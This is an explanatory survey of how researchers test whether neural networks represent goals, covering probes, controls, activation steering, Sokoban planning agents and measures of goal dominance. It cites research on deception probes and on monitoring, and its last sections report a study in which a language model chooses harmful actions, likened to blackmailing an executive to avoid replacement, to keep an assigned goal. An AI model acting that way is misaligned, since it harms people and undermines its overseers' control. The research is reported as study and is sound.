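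Méloux and colleagues compared linear probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, with probes on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative clearly beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the probes on BERT were significantly better only at the middle layers.

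BERT may still represent whether a review is positive. Its advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers, and the test might have detected that advantage with more data. As the researchers point out for parts of speech, much of the answer is available from the words themselves and is still there after random layers have processed them. So a probe that beats chance isn't evidence that training created the representation.

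Accuracy alone can also hide a difference between trained and untrained networks. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, linear probes scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network. But selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, where the probe relied more on recognising individual words.

An agent with random weights is a weak baseline for testing whether a probe has found a goal. A stronger one would be an agent trained in the same mazes to reach something else. It would have learned as much about walls and routes, so a difference in probe results between the two trained agents would be more likely to reflect the goal.

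The test is part of a broader proposal to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, which has an uncertainty and competes with other explanations. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations they considered and how they measured error. Sometimes the data don't distinguish between the candidates. In the smallest example that Méloux and colleagues give, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces every output when the other is switched off, so "the network uses A" and "the network uses B" fit equally well, and neither is simpler. But setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that the network uses both. The mouse's redundant cheese channels may pose the same problem.

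Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. Looking through channels by eye would qualify if a proper test followed.

### Testing 128 channels

Mini and colleagues chose their 11 cheese channels from 128 by eye. Suppose someone instead runs a statistical test on each channel, with a 5% chance of a false positive. If none of the channels is related to cheese, the expected number of false positives is 128 × 0.05 = 6.4. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%.

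The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 128, or about 0.0004. The chance of even one false hit is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With B random copies, however, the random-copy test can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so reaching this threshold takes at least 2,559 copies. Comparing the best channel in the trained network with the best channel in each random copy needs only 19 copies, because it is a single test and the threshold stays at 0.05.

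This isn't an argument against the 11 channels, since nobody knows how often inspection by eye gives false hits, and the patching experiments provided separate evidence. Another option is to choose the channels on one set of mazes and test only those on a second set. Testing only 11 candidates raises the significance threshold to about 0.0045.

The number of tests is often larger than it appears. A researcher who tries five layers, three token positions and four definitions of the target has run 60 tests before deciding which one to publish.

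### Correlated goals and contexts

The mouse's training didn't separate the cheese from the corner, and a probe's training data can have the same flaw. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell whether an agent is after a key or a gem, but 95% of the runs with a key are in dark mazes and 95% of those with a gem are in bright ones. A probe that reads only brightness will score 95%. Held-out runs from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, because they contain the same correlation. The probe will score zero on runs with keys in bright mazes and gems in dark ones.

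*Probing the Probes* (2025) finds that ordinary linear probes often have high accuracy while relying heavily on features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it. The paper compares these probes with ones deliberately built to detect such features. The remedy is to construct cases where the goal is present without its usual context, or the context without the goal, and to report accuracy on those cases separately.

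### Somebody else's goal

Language models also represent goals that belong to other people. To continue a story about a thief, a model has to track what the thief is after, and to help a customer, it has to track what the customer wants. A probe might detect one of these goals and give the false impression that it is the model's own.

Deception probes have shown this problem. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which earlier deception probes often gave false alarms on honest text that resembles deception, such as harmless sarcasm and recited material. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on a model that plays a persona with false beliefs. All eight are linear, and the paper treats the test mainly as a comparison of their training data.

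Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of information are separable. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), models play characters from other eras. A probe that separates what people of an era believed from what they thought false is almost at right angles to the probe for truth. The paper warns, though, that the truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

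Researchers can check a probe for the model's own goal by keeping the goal the same and changing who has it. The probe should score high when the model has to fetch a key, and low when only a character in the text wants the key.

### What a linear probe cannot read

A negative result can be just as misleading. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with a non-linear output stage to do division modulo 97. The network was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20% of the time. The activations contained the answer and the network used it, but it was mostly in a form that the linear probe couldn't decode. In some other training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

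Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes usually work on ordinary transformers because many of the connections inside them are linear. Information that a linear connection reads out has to lie in the same directions in every context. But this argument applies only to information that the network reads out linearly. If a network first combined its goal with the maze's layout non-linearly, the goal itself might not be linearly decodable.

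Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect further exceptions, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They also describe linear probes that performed poorly because of the labels used. On a network trained on the board game Othello, the probes distinguished black stones from white ones with 62% to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. A probe for "the blue key" could fail in the same way on an agent that represents "the nearest key" or "the next object in the sequence".

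After a negative result, it is worth trying labels defined from the agent's point of view and a small non-linear probe with a control task. The probe should also read the whole layer, since a goal spread across many channels may not show up in any one of them.

### The wrong layer, or the wrong moment

In the key collector, the current target could be decoded from the middle layers but not from the first or last. Probing only the last layer would have led to the conclusion that the agent had no target. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid became harder to decode after the model had reasoned. Probing every layer and token position solves this but requires correcting for more tests.

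A goal may also be inactive in the situations tested. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys could not show up in grids without keys. If a goal becomes active in one situation out of 1,000, it has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random runs.

Even an active goal may take forms that one probe can't cover. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe for deception raised the AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit than to the gain a monitor would achieve in use.

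The most direct safeguard is a positive control. The researcher trains an agent to have a known goal, runs the same search on it and checks whether the probe finds that goal. If it doesn't, failing to find a goal in another agent is little evidence that the agent lacks one.

### A goal that nobody labelled

A supervised probe has one row of weights for each label that the researcher wrote, so it can test whether an agent's goal is the cheese or the corner, but it can't by itself reveal a goal that nobody thought of. Softmax makes this worse because it forces the probabilities of the listed labels to add up to 1. If the agent is heading for a third place, the probe may still give "corner" a probability of 90%. Adding a "neither" label helps only if the researcher has examples of it. The Sokoban study had the same limit, since Bush and colleagues chose in advance which concepts to look for.

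Even when researchers suspect a particular goal, correct labels can be hard to get. *Telling FIBS* (2026) shows how much work labelling takes for beliefs. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions in a neutral setting and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer, and labelled its answer deceptive if it switched. To label goals this way, researchers would need a neutral setting in which the agent reliably reveals its goal.

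Labels can also group together things that are separate inside the network. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers what would have to be true of a model for a deception probe to work. The easiest case would be a feature that is active whenever the model deceives, but outsiders label behaviour by external criteria, which may not match any such feature. For example, an agent that hoards coins and keys might seem to have one goal, "hoarding", but actually have two unrelated mechanisms.

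Unsupervised methods such as SAEs are trained without labels, so they can find features nobody was looking for. A researcher still has to recognise such a feature as a goal, and the usual quality measures are a poor guide. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, automated scores for how well a feature could be explained were similar to those for trained models. But features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models were less tied to single tokens.

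Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead. SAEs whose dictionary entries had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The recovered features were almost entirely the most common ones. Such an SAE would probably miss a goal that is active in only a few situations.

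### What a credible report should include

Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state their comparisons, their uncertainty and the scope of their claims. For a goal-like representation, that would mean reporting:

- the candidate goals, and how the researchers decided which label each example got;
- the probe's accuracy next to its results on a control task, on the raw input and on an untrained network, preferably with a network trained for another goal as well;
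- accuracy on new situations that separate the goal from its usual location and appearance, and from goals that belong to the user or a character;
- every layer, channel, token position and label the researchers tried, with a threshold corrected for that number;
- how much the result varies between probes and between separately trained networks;
- the range of situations tested and, if the search found nothing, whether the same method detects a goal known to be present;
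- whether the claim is only that the goal is decodable or also that it influences behaviour, which requires an intervention.

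## Does a goal that can be read also drive behaviour?

A probe can pass all these controls on a network that never uses the information, like network B in the invented example. To find out whether a network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

Researchers can test whether a representation drives a behaviour by removing it or inserting it. The representation is necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. It is sufficient if inserting it produces the behaviour while the rest of the network runs as usual. If the mouse's cheese representation is both, removing it should stop the mouse from going to the cheese, and inserting a representation of cheese at another location should send the mouse there.

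A representation can pass one test and fail the other. The mouse's cheese channels are redundant, so removing one may not change the mouse's behaviour, even though putting a false cheese position in that channel can redirect the mouse. Conversely, the mouse needs its representation of the walls to reach the cheese, but inserting a wall into that representation doesn't create an attraction to cheese.

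### Removing what a probe reads

The removal test comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They wanted to know which properties of a sentence BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and then removed the direction that the probe read. For a direction w of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − (w·h)w,

after which the probe's score, w·h′, is always zero. They trained another probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then had to predict words from the stripped activations.

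Removing any directions discards some information, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. With nothing removed, BERT got about 94% of the words right.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
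| part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly uses parts of speech. Phrase boundaries are almost as easy to decode, but removing them didn't hurt the model at all. The result for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Removing them meant removing 738 directions from activation vectors with only 768 dimensions, which ruins the model whichever directions are removed.

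The phrase result is limited too, because the researchers removed the information just before the final prediction, and BERT may have used it in an earlier layer. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. The method also leaves behind any information that a linear probe can't read. So if removing information doesn't change the predictions, that shows only that the network doesn't depend on this form of the information at this layer.

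### A plan that researchers can rewrite

The Sokoban agent is the best-studied game-playing network that passes such tests. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable and planning ahead helps. Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one step to the next. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is an 8-by-8 grid that matches the board. Before every move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. It has no built-in simulator of the game or planning procedure.

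For each square, the researchers probed for the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both concepts have five labels: up, down, left, right and never. The smaller probes read the 32 activations at the square itself and have 32 × 5 = 160 weights, while the larger ones read a block of nine squares and have 1,440. Probes this small have little capacity to compute a route themselves. The probes performed about equally well in all three layers.

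Together, the labels for all the squares form a map of arrows, which often trace a connected route from each box to a target. Bush and colleagues watched these maps change from tick to tick. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and in some levels a longer route that worked replaced a blocked one. They selected these examples, but they also measured the trend. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved as the ticks went by, as one would expect if the network were refining a plan.

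To test whether the agent follows the plan, they edited it. Each label k has a vector of probe weights wₖ, and they added it to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the direction that starts the long route, until the agent had made that first move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels the routes were paths for the agent to walk, and in another 200 they were paths for pushing a box. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from probes with random weights.

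| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The result is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked. Random vectors worked surprisingly often for the agent's route, though the probe vectors did far better. The random vectors perhaps worked there because these levels have only two routes, and any disturbance on the short one may be enough to turn the agent away. The researchers specified only the first move of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest.

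This shows that the plan representation is sufficient to drive behaviour, at least in these levels. But it represents a plan rather than a goal. The agent's goal was the same throughout, as the boxes ended up on the targets whichever route it took.

### Harder levels and the next target

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a tougher test on a network of the same design. They used difficult levels from a standard collection and edited the activations at a single square. Their edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

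h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p / ‖p‖²,

where p is the probe's weight vector and ‖p‖ its length. They also probed for the box that the agent would push next and the target that it would fill next. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and the last column counts a case as a success if any of the alternatives the researchers tried worked.

| Probe for | F1 | Behaviour followed the edit | Any alternative worked |
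|---|---|---|---|
| direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The next target is the most goal-like of the four, and editing it had the least effect. The network may still use its next target, because the probe for it was also the least accurate and the researchers may have edited in a poor direction. They also changed one square while the rest of the board still held the old plan, which they suggest is a reason the agent usually went back to a better plan once they stopped editing. The right edit strength was also hard to find, since weak edits did nothing and strong ones made the agent act at random.

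The agent's own direction had an effect of 7% here, compared with over 90% in Bush and colleagues' levels. The networks were trained separately, but the difference in levels probably matters more. In ordinary Sokoban, the agent's path mostly follows from where the boxes have to go. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent could take different paths, and their edits covered a whole route at every step. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths, they too could control the agent's choice by editing its direction on the first step. How strongly a representation drives behaviour therefore depends on the situations in which researchers test it.

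### From probes to channels

In a follow-up study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels by eye and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. These path channels can be read without a probe. One, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

For the removal test, the researchers erased a channel's memory of the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. This keeps the activations closer to those in training than holding them at zero would. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Since erasing more channels might simply do more damage, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. That cut the share by 41.3%, about four times as much as erasing the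 37 other channels.

For the insertion test, Taufeeque and colleagues set channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the channels for box movement, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. With the channels for agent movement, it worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7%. They argue that the probes had put some of their weight on channels that only correlate with the plan. Editing the channels that hold just the next action worked about 99% of the time, but this is less informative because the network has already made its decision by then, so the edit comes close to choosing the move by hand.

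The researchers also traced how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend a route one square at a time. Where the route hits a wall, activations turn negative, and the negative values spread back along the route and erase it. In one level, when the researchers forced these values to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Channels for different directions also suppress each other, so only the stronger of two routes stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two of these channels, both routes stayed active.

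In one experiment, the agent seemed to take whichever route its network could finish drawing first, even if that route was longer. The researchers gave it a level with a route of 13 squares and one of 7, and started the network with both routes already drawn except for their last two squares. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In normal play, the network can usually complete the shorter route first. Because the agent usually takes short routes and loses 0.1 points of reward for every step, an observer might conclude that it has a goal of finishing quickly. If this single level is typical, the agent behaves as if it had that goal, but the goal isn't represented anywhere as a quantity.

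Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser and treat its path activations as something like a value function. Their interventions don't fully support that conclusion. They edited channels for movement, but not the eight channels that mostly mark the locations of targets. The 2024 study looked for a mechanism that compares the values of whole plans and didn't find one. The researchers also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, which is the nearest thing in this game to a choice between goals. The evidence that the plan drives behaviour is much stronger, and four other separately trained networks developed similar channels.

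### Features that a probe reads and the model hardly uses

The probe in the Sokoban network read a real representation, though slightly imprecisely. In one language model, the parts that matter to a probe are mostly different from the parts that matter to behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements to label true or false and told it to answer incorrectly. The probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98.

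They then used an SAE with 16,384 features to decompose the probe. If feature i has strength fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's score is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ), where w is the probe's weight vector. They ranked the features in two ways: by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each feature lines up with the probe, and by how much a small change in each feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, a small overlap but well above the 0.6 expected by chance.

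Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap was narrower on statements that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features, where removing features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

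The model uses the direction the probe found, since removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. But the researchers couldn't identify the important features from the probe's weights alone. A feature can line up closely with the probe but be inactive most of the time, so that removing it changes little. When the researchers also took each feature's strength into account, removing 16 features was enough to flip 17.6% of answers.

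Removing 16 shared features made the model answer "False" more often but didn't make it honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. These features do affect the model's answers, but the direction of the changes is another reason to be cautious about their labels.

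### Effects where a probe finds little

The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision model that counts up to ten black shapes in a picture. The model has one token for each patch of the picture, plus a CLS token from which it produces its answer.

One experiment used two pictures that both contained shape A, one of which also contained a second shape. Copying (patching) A's middle-layer activations from the two-shape picture into the run on the one-shape picture changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. A looked the same in both pictures, so its token must have carried information about the total. Yet linear probes on such tokens recovered the count poorly in these layers. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching the tokens had no effect. Probes on the CLS token reached 90% accuracy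 by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still copying information from the shapes to the CLS token. Later layers would therefore overwrite a count patched into the CLS token too early, and would no longer copy one patched into a shape's token too late. This is consistent with the final layers, where the information is present but no longer passed on.

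The difference between the two tests partly explains the result for the middle layers. The probes had to predict the exact count from 1 to 10, whereas the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. In a picture with three shapes, patching one of them raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, so these tokens may carry a rough count. The study covers one model and 20 pairs of pictures.

These studies don't concern goals (one is about whether statements are true, and the counting model in the other doesn't act), so their percentages don't measure how often a decodable goal has no effect on behaviour. But in agents too, the best place to read information may be the wrong place to change it. A researcher who finds an agent's target in one layer should intervene in the others as well, including those where the probe does badly. Such a mismatch might explain why patching GPT-OSS-20B at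 the layer where the map probe worked best never changed its move.

The gap between decoding a representation and changing behaviour through it can also differ between models with similar probe accuracy. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent facts such as Tokyo being part of Japan in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For groups of animals and other organisms, they could decode the right group 75% of the time from Llama 3.1 8B and 80% of the time from Qwen3 14B. Editing along the same directions changed the model's prediction as intended 53% of the time in Llama but only 12% in Qwen. A successful intervention in one model therefore does not guarantee that a similarly decodable representation affects predictions in another.

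### When an edit takes a different route

Successful steering is better evidence than a probe that a goal representation drives behaviour, but it isn't conclusive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can produce the right behaviour by activating a "dormant parallel pathway", a part of the network that could affect the output but normally plays no role.

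An example is a mouse controlled by a network with three activations, h = (x, 0, x), where x is 1 when the cheese is on the right and −1 when it is on the left. The mouse turns right if the score 2h₂ + h₃ is positive and left if it is negative. In ordinary runs only h₃ affects the turn, because the score does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero.

Suppose a researcher discovers that the sum h₁ + h₂ always equals x. It is a perfect probe for the side of the cheese. The researcher takes a run with the cheese on the right, h = (1, 0, 1), and patches this sum from 1 to −1, the value from a run with the cheese on the left. The smallest edit that does this subtracts 1 from each of the two activations:

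| Run | h | Score | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheese on the right | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | right |
| cheese on the left | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | left |
| right, with the sum patched | (0, −1, 1) | −1 | left |
| right, with h₁ and h₂ replaced whole | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | right |

The patched run gets the same score as a run with the cheese actually on the left. But the edit produced that score by changing h₂, which stays at zero without intervention, while h₃ still encoded cheese on the right. Removing the direction, as in amnesic probing, is just as misleading. It gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and a score of 0, as if the mouse had depended on that direction. Replacing h₁ and h₂ entirely with their values from the other run reveals the mistake, because h₂ stays at zero and the score does not change.

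*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports effects of this kind in unmodified models on natural tasks when researchers train the direction they patch, so the problem isn't confined to networks built to show it. Most of these effects run through attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between tokens.

A direction that can steer an agent to the corner might play no part in the agent's normal behaviour. Someone monitoring that direction would then get no warning when the agent headed for the corner without being steered. Makelov and colleagues still see some use in patching a direction, but they ask for further evidence that the network itself uses that direction.

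### Checks on an intervention

An edit should keep activations within the range reached in ordinary runs. Clamping the key collector's activations to zero met this condition, which is partly why that result was convincing. In the three-activation example, checking each activation separately would reveal the problem, because h₂ leaves its usual value of zero. Checking only the edit's size would miss it, because the edit has a length of about 1.4 and the two ordinary runs are 2.8 apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* makes the same point about trained directions, which can set off a dormant pathway without leaving the scale of natural activations. A stricter check is whether the whole edited vector resembles any that the network produces by itself.

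Researchers should also compare the edit with random ones of the same size, at the same places and for the same number of steps. In Sakata and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the learned directions changed the prediction as intended 56% of the time, while random directions of equal length did so 0.14% of the time. But a few random edits may not be enough. Bush and colleagues tried five, and the success rates for the agent's route varied with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Random directions may also be too weak a comparison, since most directions in a large network have very little effect. An edit aimed at some other meaningful property is a stricter test. Tiwari and colleagues made a similar comparison using the 16 features most aligned with their probe. Removing those features took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the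 shared features, but flipped fewer answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference.

Finally, the network should remain competent. Well-formed output is not enough to show this for a language model. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every answer was still "True" or "False", but a model that always answered "False" would also pass. Bush and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the agent to finish the level. Similarly, an agent steered towards a false target should still find its way around the walls to reach it.

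An edit that improves performance is even stronger evidence, because damaging a network rarely improves it. The Sokoban network was trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it fails a winding test level on boards larger than 15 by 15 because its plans fade before they reach the target. Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights that maintain and extend plans 1.2 times as large, and the network then solved such levels up to 25 by 25.

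## How can one tell whether one goal dominates?

Interventions can show that two goal representations both drive an agent's behaviour, but not necessarily which one prevails when they conflict. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and the key collector took the blue key first in 93% of its runs. Both figures depend on which mazes the researchers used. The mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese is near the corner, so test mazes with the cheese further away would have given a lower percentage for the same network.

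A researcher also can't compare the strength of two drives by how accurately a probe reads them. Probe accuracy measures how cleanly the activations separate the labels, which is weak evidence of how strongly the rest of the network responds to the difference. In the invented network C, the pull towards the corner is a constant in the weights. A probe on C's activations reads which side the cheese is on almost perfectly but detects nothing about the corner, even though the mouse usually goes there. The size of the activations is no better a measure because, as in the thermostat, it can change without changing behaviour.

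### Choice share

The simplest measure of dominance is choice share, the percentage of conflicts in which the agent pursues goal A rather than goal B. It requires situations where the two goals call for different actions, so a maze with the cheese on the way to the corner gives no evidence for either goal. Runs that end at neither outcome need a separate category, because otherwise an agent that gets lost half the time may seem to prefer whichever goal the researcher treats as the default. Even with 100 independent runs, a share of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 70%, so it is only weak evidence of a preference.

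### The indifference point

A researcher can also vary one feature of the conflict, x, and find the value at which the agent is equally likely to choose either goal. The usual model is

P(A) = σ(wx + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s).

The probability is one half when wx + b = 0, so the indifference point is x = −b/w. Suppose x is the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and fitting the formula to a mouse's choices gives w = −0.2 and b = 3 (invented numbers). The indifference point is then 3/0.2 = 15 steps.

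| Steps to the cheese | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(cheese) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

In a test set where the cheese is 5 steps away in half the mazes and 10 in the rest, this mouse's choice share for cheese is 81%. With distances of 20 and 25 steps, the share is 19%. Two laboratories using these different test sets could therefore report opposite dominant goals for the same network. If both tested a wide enough range of distances, they would both find an indifference point near 15 steps.

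The slope w measures how sharply the choice depends on the feature. A mouse with w = −1 and b = 15 is also indifferent at 15 steps, but it goes to the cheese 99% of the time at 10 steps and less than 1% of the time at 20. If w is close to zero, the feature hardly affects the choice, and the indifference point −b/w can take almost any value. An indifference point of 60 steps means little if no test maze has a route longer than 30.

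The indifference point can also depend on other features. If the formula includes the cheese's distance from the corner, z, as in σ(−0.2x − 0.1z + 4), the mouse is indifferent at 15 steps when z is 10 and at 10 steps when z is 20. The mouse is indifferent along a whole line of combinations of x and z, so a single number gives the indifference point only for a fixed z.

### The size of edit that reverses a choice

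A third measure uses steering. The researcher finds a case where the agent chooses A, adds a direction for B to the activations, and increases its strength until the choice changes. If A's score exceeds B's by m, and each unit of strength closes the gap by k, the choice changes at a strength of m/k. Needing a high strength would seem to mean that A dominates strongly.

However, k depends on the direction as well as on the agent. If the gap is 2, a direction that closes the gap by 0.5 per unit of strength needs a strength of 4, while a poorly chosen direction that closes it by 0.1 per unit needs 20, even though the preference is the same. Layers also differ in scale. An edit of length 4 is large in a layer where activation vectors typically have a length of 10, but small in one where they have a length of 100. A small edit may also reverse a choice through a part of the network that normally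 plays no role, as in the example of the dormant pathway.

Berg and Kaiser (2026) offer a practical solution to part of the scale problem in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They steered seven language models along a direction that separates passages about pleasant states from passages about unpleasant ones. They measured the typical length R of each model's activation vectors on neutral text, then found the largest fraction ρ of R that noticeably changed the tone of the model's writing and still left it coherent. A dose d is an edit of length dρR, and edits of the same length in random directions serve as controls. This makes doses comparable within a model, but less so between models, because ρ depends on how much steering each model can take while still writing coherently. The method also doesn't test whether the direction is a good one.

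### Keeping a goal or avoiding a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, come closest to measuring an indifference point in a language model. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could keep only by doing something harmful, as in the well-known safety tests where a model blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, described each conflict in a few lines, and asked the model to answer with one of two labels.

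A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The researchers subtracted the refusing label's logit from the harmful label's logit to get a margin d. The probability of choosing harm over refusal is then σ(d). They averaged the margin over several wordings and orders of the options.

In separate questions, the model compared goals with goals (which would be worse to lose?) and harms with harms (which is more severe?). The researchers fitted a scale of importance G and a scale of severity H to these answers, and the scales agreed with the direction of 99% and 98% of the comparisons. They then predicted the margins with

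d ≈ α + β_G G − β_H H.

This formula explained 55.8% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 23.4% for goals alone and 30.2% for harms alone. It did almost as well when a goal (54.4%) or a harm (55.7%) was entirely absent from the fit. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm added little. Setting d to zero gives each goal an indifference point, the severity (α + β_G G)/β_H above which the model should refuse.

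So the choice looks more like weighing two considerations than obeying a fixed rule such as "never do harm" or "always keep the goal". The formula describes this weighing only roughly. When the researchers let each goal and harm have its own effect on the margin, the explained share rose to 81%, so something about particular goals and harms matters beyond their importance and severity. The two goals taken from earlier safety tests were near the middle of the importance scale, so a rate of harmful behaviour measured with them would probably have been different with other goals.

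To check whether the label predicts action, Jaipersaud and Creager inserted each answer into the transcript and told the model to act by calling one of two tools. The model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after the harmful label and 3.4% of the time after the refusing one. The overall rate of harmful action was close to 100% in 135 of the 252 conflicts and close to zero in 62. However, the model could see the answer attributed to it and may have acted to stay consistent with it. The test therefore shows that the model follows through on a stated choice, but not that it would have acted the same way without stating one.

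### The same conflict in another form

The researchers next presented 94 of the conflicts in other ways. Some were short fictional scenarios that contained all the facts. Others used a simulated mailbox, where the model used tools to work through messages.

| Presentation | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| scenario, answer with a label | 37.5% |
| scenario, describe the next action | 47.8% |
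| scenario, call a tool | 73.8% |
| mailbox, messages open, harmful option pointed out | 45.3% |
| mailbox, messages open, option not pointed out | 25.4% |
| mailbox, model has to find the messages | 2.8% |

The model's choice share runs from 2.8% to 73.8% depending on how the conflict is presented, so a claim that it puts its goal above avoiding harm, or the reverse, is meaningful only if it specifies the presentation. Adding the fictional scenario lowered the margins by about 7.5 on average but roughly preserved the ranking of the conflicts (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order). That shift is large enough that, by the researchers' fitted line, a conflict with a margin of 7, where the model chooses harm 99.9% of the time, becomes close to an even choice once the scenario is added.

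A low rate of harm can also come from failing to decide. The researchers therefore split it into two factors:

harmful rate = share of runs that reach either outcome × share of those that are harmful.

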